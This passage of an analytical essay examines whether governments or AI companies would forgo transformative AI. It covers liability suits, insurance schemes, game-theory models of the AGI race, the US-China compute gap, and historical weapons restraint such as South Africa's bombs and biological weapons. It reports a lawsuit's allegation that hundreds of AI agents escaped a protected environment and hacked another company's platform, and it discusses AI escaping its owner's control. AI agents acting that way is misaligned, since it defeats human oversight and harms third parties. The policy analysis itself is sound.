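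Courts can act under existing law. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI for negligence, product liability and deceptive practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) argues that such suits could force companies to tighten their safeguards while legislators remain divided.

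A developer may not be able to defend itself by showing that it was as careful as its competitors. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat lost its cargo because it had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one at the time, but the court still found the owner at fault, since a radio cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find a whole industry's safety practices inadequate. But a court can award damages only after someone has been harmed.

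### The suit to stop development

In November 2026 four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a California court to act before a catastrophe by barring AI companies from developing or deploying new models of the most advanced kind. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants.

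The nonprofits argue that the companies are breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they identify five such practices, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning about the insurance industry. They also allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days.

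An injunction would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because a company can obey an order to stop even if it could not pay for a disaster. But the plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Private parties suing under this law must show that they have already lost money or property, and a judge may think that legislators should make decisions about a whole technology. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

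If the plaintiffs won, the companies would stop because a judge had ordered them to. The suit could still affect what companies choose to do, but perhaps not as the plaintiffs would like. If candid warnings become evidence in court, executives have a reason to stop giving them, which would make it harder for others to tell which owners see the danger.

### Charging for a disaster that no court could judge

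Nobody could sue a company after human extinction, so ordinary liability adds nothing to its reasons for avoiding extinction. Several proposals are meant to make companies pay beforehand.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose there would be, on average, 1,000 lesser accidents for every catastrophe of the same kind costing $10 trillion. If courts added $10 billion to the damages for each lesser accident, the company's expected added payments would equal the expected harm from the catastrophe. Trout likewise recommended in 2024 that developers be liable for events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses, even if the developer was not at fault.

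These schemes work only if a smaller accident happens before the catastrophe. The court would then have to estimate how close that accident came to catastrophe, which experts cannot reliably do. American constitutional law also usually limits punitive damages to less than ten times the actual harm. Finally, damages beyond what a company can pay add no deterrence, so a company with $5 billion has no more to fear from a $10 billion award than from a $5 billion one.

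Compulsory insurance would make a company pay premiums even if no accident happened. In a 2025 paper, Trout recommends that the law require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer they own together. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would presumably benefit from more demand for AI insurance, although it did not fund the research. An insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would have reason to inspect its customers and demand safer practices. Nuclear operators set up a similar joint insurer, which requires them to belong to an industry body that inspects plants. When one utility did not heed the body's warnings, the body took them to the utility's board and helped to force out the chief executive.

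Trout wants a cap on liability because he thinks insurance would otherwise be too expensive. He argued in 2024 that a cap far above $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less without making them more careful. Someone who hopes companies will decline to own transformative AI might see this effect as the best reason to remove the cap.

Private insurers cannot cover extinction, but Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for that risk, which would work as a tax. Even at a low value of $1 million per life, the death of 8 billion people would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year would justify an annual premium of $8 billion, which a leading developer might be able to pay. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent over a decade is roughly 1 percent a year, which would justify an annual premium of $80 trillion,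 more than half of the world's annual output. A government that believed the estimate and charged the full premium would in effect ban private ownership.

A regulator could also make developers deposit collateral before they train a model and forfeit it if the model does serious harm. This would guarantee some money for victims. If a developer could otherwise earn 5 percent on its money, an $80 billion deposit would cost it $4 billion a year. Trout's thought experiment suggests that even this might do little to keep a developer out, and it would take a still larger penalty to deter one that feared being overtaken by a rival.

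These schemes work only if the government is willing to let the cost of the danger keep companies out. If the law required full insurance and nobody would sell it, private development would have to stop. Legislators would then have to decide whether to leave it stopped or have the government take on the risk, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1957.

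## Why a catastrophe shared by all may not stop rivals

A government or company with rivals has to consider what happens if it holds back and one of them goes ahead. In the 1950s, a company could avoid paying for a reactor accident by staying out of nuclear power. Staying out of a race for transformative AI might not offer the same protection, because an AI that escaped its owner's control could harm everyone, including those who refused to build one. A government or company might therefore build a system it would have turned down if it had no rivals.

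### Tan's model of the race

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, put this reasoning into a mathematical model. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two rivals, such as the United States and China, each deciding when to deploy an AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Five quantities determine how they fare:

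- V is the total value of an AGI that works as intended.
- π is the probability that it does work as intended. If it doesn't, there is a global catastrophe.
- S is the follower's share of the value. Tan expects this to be close to zero, because the leader would dominate the follower both economically and militarily.
- D is the cost of the catastrophe to each side.
- I is the cost of deployment, which only the leader pays.

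The leader's expected payoff is

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower avoids the cost of deployment but suffers just as much from a catastrophe. If one side expects its rival to deploy very soon, its only choice is between leading and following, and it will want to lead as soon as L is greater than F. To find that point, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The term (1 − π)D then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

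V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This is the race threshold, the value of AGI above which each side would rather go first than second. It does not depend on D, so a worse catastrophe does not deter either side.

A leader that deployed only when it expected to gain would wait until L was above zero, which happens at

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

This break-even threshold does rise with D. When it is higher than the race threshold, there is a range of values in between where both sides rush to deploy even though each expects to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It exists when

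D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

as Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proves. Tan's own paper gives a different condition that includes V, which cannot be right because neither threshold depends on V. If the follower gets nothing, any risk of catastrophe is enough to create the region.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of working as intended, the leader would get 90 percent of its value and the follower 10 percent, and a catastrophe would cost each side 20. Each side then prefers leading to following if the AGI is worth more than about 1.56 (the race threshold), but the leader can expect a net gain only if it is worth more than about 6.94 (the break-even threshold). If the AGI is worth 4, the leader can expect 2.88 from its share of the value, minus 4 for the risk of catastrophe and 1 for deployment, or −2.12.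 The follower can expect 0.32 minus 4, or −3.68. Each side would rather lose 2.12 than 3.68, so each tries to deploy first, although both would get zero if neither deployed.

Doubling the cost of the catastrophe to 40 would lower the payoffs to −6.12 and −7.68. Going first would still be better than going second by the same amount. The break-even threshold would rise to 12.5, so the two sides would race at an expected loss over a wider range of values.

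### If the rival might hold back

Tan's conclusion depends on each side being certain that its rival will deploy. Tan treats this as the default because the race is already under way. Tan does not consider a rival that might hold back, so the calculation below extends the model to that case.

Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the owner waits. If neither deploys, both get zero, so in the example waiting has an expected payoff of −3.68q. Deploying has an expected payoff of −2.12. Waiting is therefore better as long as q is below 2.12/3.68, or about 58 percent. The limit depends heavily on the cost of the catastrophe:

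| Cost of catastrophe to each side (D) | Payoff from deploying | Payoff from waiting if the rival deploys | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.12 | −1.68 | 7% |
| 20 | −2.12 | −3.68 | 58% |
| 50 | −8.12 | −9.68 | 84% |
| 100 | −18.12 | −19.68 | 92% |

The difference between the two payoffs is the same in every row, as Tan's cancellation implies. But an owner who fears a worse catastrophe needs less assurance about its rival before it will hold back. The size of the danger stops mattering only if the catastrophe is equally likely whatever the owner does.

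Waiting may also be worth more than zero, because it leaves time to make the AGI safer. Tan assumes that the chance of success is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research makes progress. In the example, deployment would break even once the chance of success reached about 89 percent. Raising it from 80 percent to that level would add about 37 percent to the research time the two sides had already spent, or almost two years if they had spent five. They would then have a reason to deploy, so this argument supports delaying AGI, not giving it up.

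Other changes to the example make waiting less attractive. Tan describes losing the race as a loss of sovereignty, but the formula gives a follower with no share of the value a payoff of zero from a successful AGI. If that payoff were −5, waiting would be better only if q were below about 28 percent. There may also be more than one rival. If nine rivals each independently had a 10 percent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one deployed would be 61 percent, just enough to make the owner in the original example go ahead.

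Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, where a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive. A nuclear state that does not strike can expect to survive, because the threat of retaliation also deters its rival. Nobody can retaliate in the same way against a developer whose AGI succeeds. But the developer's own AGI may still fail, and in the example this risk makes deployment a losing choice unless the rival is likely to deploy. If both sides understand this, each has some reason to expect the other to wait. Each may also worry that the other is too nervous to wait, and either belief can be self-fulfilling. Tan cites Weeds (2002), who found that competitors in ordinary research races sometimes all delay, like marathon runners pacing one another before the sprint.

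### Owners who think they are safer than their rivals

So far both sides have assumed that AGI would be equally safe whoever deployed it. But many AI developers believe they would handle it better than their rivals. Dario Amodei's "race to the top" relies on the idea that Anthropic can show others how to build AI responsibly. Tan also cites Elon Musk, who founded xAI to counter competitors whose AI he considered misaligned, and Sam Altman, who has presented American-led AI as the only protection against an authoritarian alternative.

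Tan adds this belief to the model by giving the two sides different chances of success. If the follower gets no share of the value, the advantage of leading becomes

L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". The loss from a catastrophe now affects the decision, and a larger loss gives the owner more reason to go first. If the loss would be 20 and the owner thinks its own AGI is 5 percentage points more likely to work as intended than its rival's, the premium is 1, which is enough to cover the cost of deployment. The owner would then be willing to deploy an AGI with no value to keep its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. If the loss would be 100, a difference of one percentage point would be enough.

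This motive also depends on the rival being likely to deploy, but less heavily. Suppose the owner in the original example thinks its rival's AGI has only a 60 percent chance of working as intended. Letting the rival go first would then have a payoff of −7.76, so waiting is better only if q is below about 27 percent, instead of 58 percent. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore be among the least willing to leave AGI to others. This would help explain why the leaders of several AI companies keep building AI while warning that it could kill everyone. Two rivals can each believe they are safer than the other, in which case at least one is mistaken.

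Tan is pessimistic about "warning shots", meaning serious accidents that leave most people alive. In the basic model, an accident that makes people expect a worse catastrophe has no effect on the race, or speeds it up if each side thinks it is the safer one. Tan makes an exception for accidents that lead governments to change the payoffs, for example by making the leader liable.

This conclusion is probably too strong, because an accident could also teach developers that their own systems are less safe than they had thought. If both sides in the original example lowered their estimated chance of success from 80 to 70 percent, waiting would be better for any q below about 78 percent. An accident at a rival's laboratory might have the opposite effect, by convincing a developer that only the rival was careless.

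### Making the leader pay or share

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, since they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change those payoffs. One is to make the leader liable for an unsafe deployment. The follower would not share this liability, so it does not cancel out. If the follower gets no share of the value, a liability of 2D raises the race threshold to where the two sides' combined payoff breaks even. The liability must be twice D because the catastrophe harms both players. With the other numbers from the example, the threshold would rise from 1.25 to 11.25.

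Tan admits that nobody could afford a deposit worth twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller one would still raise the threshold somewhat. Tan suggests that the leader should lose the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Collecting it would then not depend on a court surviving the catastrophe. Tan also acknowledges that a state that expected AGI to make it dominant might think the deposit worth losing.

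The other proposal is to give the follower a larger share of the value. If the two sides split it equally, going first has no advantage and the race threshold becomes infinite. In the example, the follower would need about 44 percent. A company could promise to share its profits through a windfall clause. A state would find it harder to share a military advantage, and its rival might not believe a promise to do so.

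Both proposals need an enforcer. Kapelko objects that no authority has power over the states in the race, and suggests a voluntary arrangement instead. An intermediary would match laboratories that could gain by pooling chips, data or research, charge them a fee, and spend the money on alignment research. Faster safety research would raise the chance of success and lower the break-even threshold until the suicide region disappeared.

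Pooling resources would also bring AGI closer, so Kapelko sets the fee to match the extra expected harm. The scheme fails if too much of the research it funds also makes AI more capable, and Kapelko shows that expanding the scheme does not help in that case. Even if the scheme worked, neither side would have given up ownership, because the scheme would make deployment safe enough to be worthwhile.

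### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Other researchers have asked whether two rivals could agree to hold back before either is about to deploy. The answer depends largely on whether the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated than if they both defected. A promise to cooperate therefore needs enforcement. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each player prefers to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. If the players in a stag hunt trust each other to cooperate, they don't need enforcement.

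In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that the race could be either game. In their model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating, which is less safe. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

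A country that accelerates while its rival does not gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first. If this is more than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the race is a coordination game like the stag hunt. Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a slower country has a 25 percent chance of beating an accelerating one. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8, or 2, and a country's payoffs are:

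| Cost of added risk (c) | Neither accelerates | Only this country accelerates | Both accelerate | Only the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

When c is 1, accelerating is always better. When c is 3, a country does better to keep to the normal pace if its rival does. If the rival accelerates, c cancels out, much as the corresponding term does in Tan's model, and joining in is better by 2 in either row. Tan and the RAND researchers therefore agree on how to respond to a rival that is racing, but disagree about whether to assume that it will race. Tan replies that the RAND report describes the choice before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, an owner has to expect its rival to accelerate.

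In their RAND report, Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will develop AGI. Countries that cooperate are therefore only agreeing to develop it more carefully, so the report gives less support to the idea of declining AGI than its discussion of cooperation might suggest.

They also model a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn something from their AI along the way. If AGI seems far enough away and the normal pace earns more in the meantime, countries may keep to that pace even when accelerating to reach AGI first would be worth the risk. That is harder to imagine in 2026, when investors are paying for rapid progress. Racing could also cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slowed the racer down, which is another reason for restraint that they mention in their list of limitations.

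In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated competition. In Root's model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other in a single round, and repeating the game makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes catastrophic risks that build up over time.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They start from what people who want the United States to race assume: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that well-informed states put their own survival first. If so, a state's rivals might go to war to stop it from building superintelligence. An AI able to defeat any army would also be exceptionally dangerous if it escaped control. Even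 if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. A state that understood all this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it thought others would.

In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table reverses the last two payoffs, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to race.

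Another of their examples shows how easily trust could fail. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. A state that considers these outcomes equally bad should stop only if the chance of its rival building superintelligence is lower than the chance of losing control of its own.

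Some people used a simpler calculation in 2026 to argue that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe is likely enough. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from a catastrophe and p its probability. If the rival holds back, building has an expected value of (1 − p)W − pD, while holding back is worth zero. The race is therefore a stag hunt when p is greater than W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

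The cost of losing does not appear in this formula, because a state cannot lose to a rival that holds back, but it does affect how much the two sides have to trust each other. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, losing is as bad as winning is good, and each side is equally likely to win if both build. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a state should hold back as long as the chance that its rival will build is below about 56 percent. If the risk is only just above 10 percent, the state needs to be almost certain that its rival will hold back.

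### Which beliefs matter most

Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on whether an owner would build the system if it had no rivals, which is the question Jones's planner faced. The hope of a longer life greatly raises the risk an owner will accept, so two owners who agreed about the danger could be playing different games. An owner who wanted only greater wealth might hold back if its rival did, while one who hoped to live to 200 would build whatever its rival did.

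A government or company that would not build transformative AI if it had no rivals still has to judge how likely its rivals are to build it, and how bad it would be to lose to them. Tan expects rivals to build, Katzke and Futerman think that states could learn to trust one another, and the RAND researchers leave the question open. Trust probably requires a way to check what the other side is doing, since a public promise is easy to make.

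Most of these models also assume that the two sides agree on the size of the risk, but real owners do not. If one side thinks the risk is 1 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent, the confident side may build the system whatever the other does. The cautious side, knowing this, then has a reason to build too. One overconfident rival can therefore start a race that most of the others would prefer to avoid. Owners will decline because of the danger only if everyone with a realistic chance of building the system is afraid and knows that the others are too.

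### How close the United States and China are

An owner has less reason to hurry if its rival cannot build AGI soon. In November 2026, Freedom Frequency's *America and China* put American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and estimated that the United States had about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage at nine to one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, with export controls limiting Chinese laboratories' access to chips.

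The difference between individual data centres can be even larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images, estimated from these how much electricity the computers inside could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably there. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Only two of the other leading Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

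China is unlikely to close this gap quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100 chips by early 2028, far less than Colossus 2 has now. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and doubt that it will catch up by 2030. A major reason is the shortage of advanced memory chips. Epoch AI estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

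Chinese models perform much closer to American ones than one would expect from the difference in computing power. According to a joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), their performance is near the frontier, and much of their apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, Chinese laboratories would probably also slow down if American companies stopped releasing better models to copy, though they might still catch up with the models already released.

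The American lead makes waiting safer, but perhaps not for long enough. Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from deployment, the leader could ignore the race and deploy only when it expected to gain. A lead of six to nine months would cover less than half of the extra research time in the earlier example, where the two sides had already spent five years. Parrack thinks the United States can slow down anyway, because its advantage in compute matters more than its lead in months. As AI takes over more of AI research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments. Parrack also says this could go wrong if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, if export controls failed, or if the United States lost its lead by accident.

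Monitoring could make the last stage of a race more dangerous. Tan warns that a country might rush out an unsafe system of its own if it saw its rival about to succeed. A large gap in compute reduces this risk only if the country behind has nothing powerful enough to deploy, and that country might turn to sabotage instead.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have closer competitors in the United States than in China, so any of them that held back would probably be overtaken by another American company before a Chinese one. But unlike the United States and China, these companies are all subject to one government, which could order them to stop at the same time.

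## What happened when states gave up powerful technologies

Governments have sometimes cancelled work on a powerful technology or dismantled what they had built. If they did so because the technology was dangerous to own, they might do the same with transformative AI. But governments also give up weapons that work badly, cost too much, duplicate something they already have, or lose their purpose after a political change. Such cases are weak evidence that a government would turn down a technology it expected to be decisive.

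### Maas's survey of restraint

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, listed about twenty cases of restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He took them from publicly documented history and described the work as unfinished. He looked for examples of restraint and did not sample all the technologies that states have considered, so his list can't be used to estimate how common restraint is.

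Some cases are delays that nobody chose. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In other cases, governments deliberately stopped work on a technology. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, the Soviet Union cancelled an early relative of the internet called OGAS, and governments abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft over worries about risk and cost.

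Maas also notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and dismantled them. If Maas's count includes all ten countries, 21 to 28 programmes, or roughly 70 percent, ended without a bomb. But a government that commissions a study and then drops the idea has not given up much. Security scholars who count only dedicated weapons projects usually find about seventeen, so most governments that tried hard to build a bomb succeeded.

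According to Maas, people tend to underestimate how often states have chosen not to build powerful weapons. They remember the weapons that exist and the treaties that failed, but rarely hear about weapons that nobody built. When they do hear of one, they may assume that it could never have worked, because otherwise the state would have raced to build it.

A list of technologies that states gave up can also make states look more cautious than they are. Engineers propose many weapons that no army would want, and rejecting those proposals shouldn't count as restraint. Secrecy can also hide broken promises. A list made in 1975 would probably have included the Soviet Union's promise to give up biological weapons, which it was already breaking on an enormous scale.

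### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa completed six nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, reports estimates that each contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and would have had a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. The government kept the programme secret until March 1993, when President F.W. de Klerk described it to parliament. He said the plan had been for seven devices, the fewest that would allow for testing and still leave a credible deterrent (De Klerk, 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). The government feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa, saw Cuban forces building up in Angola, and did not expect outside help if it was attacked.

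South Africa's bombs were mainly a way to get foreign help. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, describes a three-phase strategy. The government would first neither confirm nor deny that it had the weapons. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would consider secretly telling a power such as the United States about them, hoping this would make that power intervene. If nobody did, it might reveal the weapons publicly or test one underground. The government never went past the first phase, and it ruled out using the bombs in an attack because it expected massive international retaliation.

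By the end of 1989, South Africa's bombs had lost most of their purpose. Cuba had agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops from Angola, Namibia was about to become independent, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk told parliament that the deterrent had become superfluous and was an obstacle to better foreign relations. He also expected the country to benefit from joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Membership made it easier to exchange technology with other countries and had already led the United States to lift its nuclear sanctions. A secret CIA report from the day after the speech repeated his explanation that regional threats had declined.

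Scholars disagree about how much the lower threat mattered. Some accept the security explanation, while others put more weight on international disapproval of nuclear weapons and on the government's wish to regain respect abroad as it dismantled apartheid (reviewed in Egeland, 2021, *A theory of nuclear disarmament*). Cost was probably a minor reason, since Stumpf put the whole programme at about $200 million over ten years.

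Neither de Klerk nor Stumpf gives fear of the bombs themselves as a reason for destroying them. The government understood from the beginning that using them could be ruinous, but kept them for as long as it felt threatened.

South Africa did not reverse its decision. De Klerk appointed a professor of nuclear physics to check that the dismantling teams had accounted for every gram of nuclear material and destroyed the hardware and design information. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then spent 21 months comparing the enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium South Africa had declared, and in September 1993 the agency's member states accepted that the declaration was complete. South Africa also made it a crime for its citizens to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

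South Africa could give up the weapons without giving up its nuclear industry. De Klerk assured parliament that the investment had not been wasted, because the country still had its enrichment technology and would use the uranium from the bombs to make medical isotopes. An AI developer would find it harder to give up only the dangerous part of its business, since a single model can do both profitable and dangerous work.

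### Biological weapons and the Soviet breach

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to Congress by a co-author of a history of the Soviet programme.

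The United States had confirmed in secret field trials that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale, so military uselessness does not explain the decision to renounce them. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, considers it plausible that American planners feared hostile poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. By renouncing the weapons, President Nixon could give the misleading impression that they were not worth the effort. The review also points to the Vietnam War, during which the United States faced intense criticism at home and abroad for using toxic herbicides. Egeland adds that a norm against using disease as a weapon was slowly emerging.

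This is the clearest case here of danger influencing a government that could have kept the weapon. It supports part of Bill Joy's 2000 argument, that a powerful state might be safer without a technology that others could easily copy. But American planners mainly feared what other countries would do with biological weapons, which would have helped weaker countries catch up. The United States also kept its expensive nuclear arsenal, which few countries could match.

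Britain, which had already ended its own programme, proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. During the final negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. States signed the treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It has 188 parties, according to Lawfare.

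The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Leitenberg, the programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Seven or eight reserve plants could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them. The likely targets were in Europe and China, and none of the systems could have reached any part of the United States except Alaska.

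American deception may have made things worse. After the 1969 announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 history that such false stories might have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production. In 2014, Leitenberg told Congress that, based on his interviews with former officials and scientists, he did not think the deception had affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. Both views could be right if the Soviet Union would have cheated anyway but made more anthrax because it thought the Americans were cheating too.

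Soviet leaders then struggled to end the programme. The director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain in 1989, and from May 1990 to July 1991 American and British officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed, while his own military officials lied to him about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, apparently believing a decree would be enough. He left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to inspectors, but its negotiators obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996. In April 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), a US government report found that Russia still had an offensive programme in violation of the convention.

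The United States nevertheless stuck to its decision to give up biological weapons, even after learning that the Soviet Union had kept them. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme between 1971 and 1992. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because it had another way to deter an attack. A government that expected transformative AI to decide the balance of power could not as easily tolerate a rival that secretly kept developing it.

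### Weapons that no state deployed

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, for example to poison a city or to keep an army out of an area. In *Death Dust*, Potter, Bidgood and colleagues found that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Iraq all pursued such weapons, and that Egypt probably did. At least three states tested them, including Iraq, which built and tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s. There is no evidence that any state ever deployed one.

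Some early supporters of radiological weapons considered them necessary only until more powerful nuclear arms could replace them, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested nuclear weapons by 1952. Egypt had no such replacement. According to a chapter summary for *Death Dust*, its radiological programme relied almost entirely on foreign help, and it gave up for reasons unrelated to its progress towards a nuclear bomb. Potter and his colleagues group the usual explanations for why states adopt or drop weapons into five categories: security threats, bureaucratic politics, scientific breakthroughs, resources and prestige. They don't include fear of the weapon itself as a category, although they do ask whether there is a taboo against radiological weapons like the one against nuclear or biological weapons.

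Fear is easier to find in the response to a bomb that Edward Teller, a co-inventor of the hydrogen bomb, proposed in July 1954. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), Teller told a committee of scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission that his laboratory at Livermore was designing a 1,000-megaton device called Gnomon, which would set off a 10,000-megaton device called Sundial. Sundial would have been about 670 times as powerful as a 15-megaton bomb, a size that Teller already considered modest. Members of the committee were shocked, and one objected that it would contaminate the Earth. The physicist I. I. Rabi suspected that the proposal was an "advertising stunt".

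The adviser who worried about contaminating the Earth feared a weapon whose harm its owner could not confine to an enemy, and many people fear the same of transformative AI. Yet Livermore kept working on Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, though the test never took place. Maas lists Teller's Sundial bomb as a case of restraint, but it is unclear how much fear contributed. Ordinary hydrogen bombs could already destroy any city, so there was little military reason to build Sundial even if it had been safe to own.

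### Whether any state gave up something decisive

None of these governments gave up a weapon that it still believed it needed for survival or dominance. South Africa had once thought its bombs might save it from invasion, and destroyed them only after the threat had faded. The United States could do without biological weapons, but the Soviet military wanted them and kept them. No state seems to have thought it needed radiological weapons or Sundial.

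When the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were left with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. They did not have the launch codes for the long-range missiles, but Egeland notes that they could probably have broken the codes in time, and that Belarus and Ukraine controlled many shorter-range weapons that needed no codes. All three countries gave the weapons up, even though they had reason to fear that Russia would try to restore its control over them. A senior Ukrainian official described joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as "a kind of passport to the international community of civilized nations". However, these countries had inherited the weapons only recently and did not have all the industry needed to make and maintain them. They were also new states that badly needed foreign recognition.

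Sweden stopped its nuclear programme while the Soviet Union, its neighbour, was building up a huge arsenal. Many people doubted that the United States would risk a nuclear war to defend Western Europe. A bitter public debate eventually left the bomb's strongest supporters politically isolated. Sweden's decision is difficult to explain by security alone, so it is good evidence that public opposition can stop a government from acquiring a useful weapon. But Sweden had not yet built a bomb, and a small arsenal would not have made it a great power.

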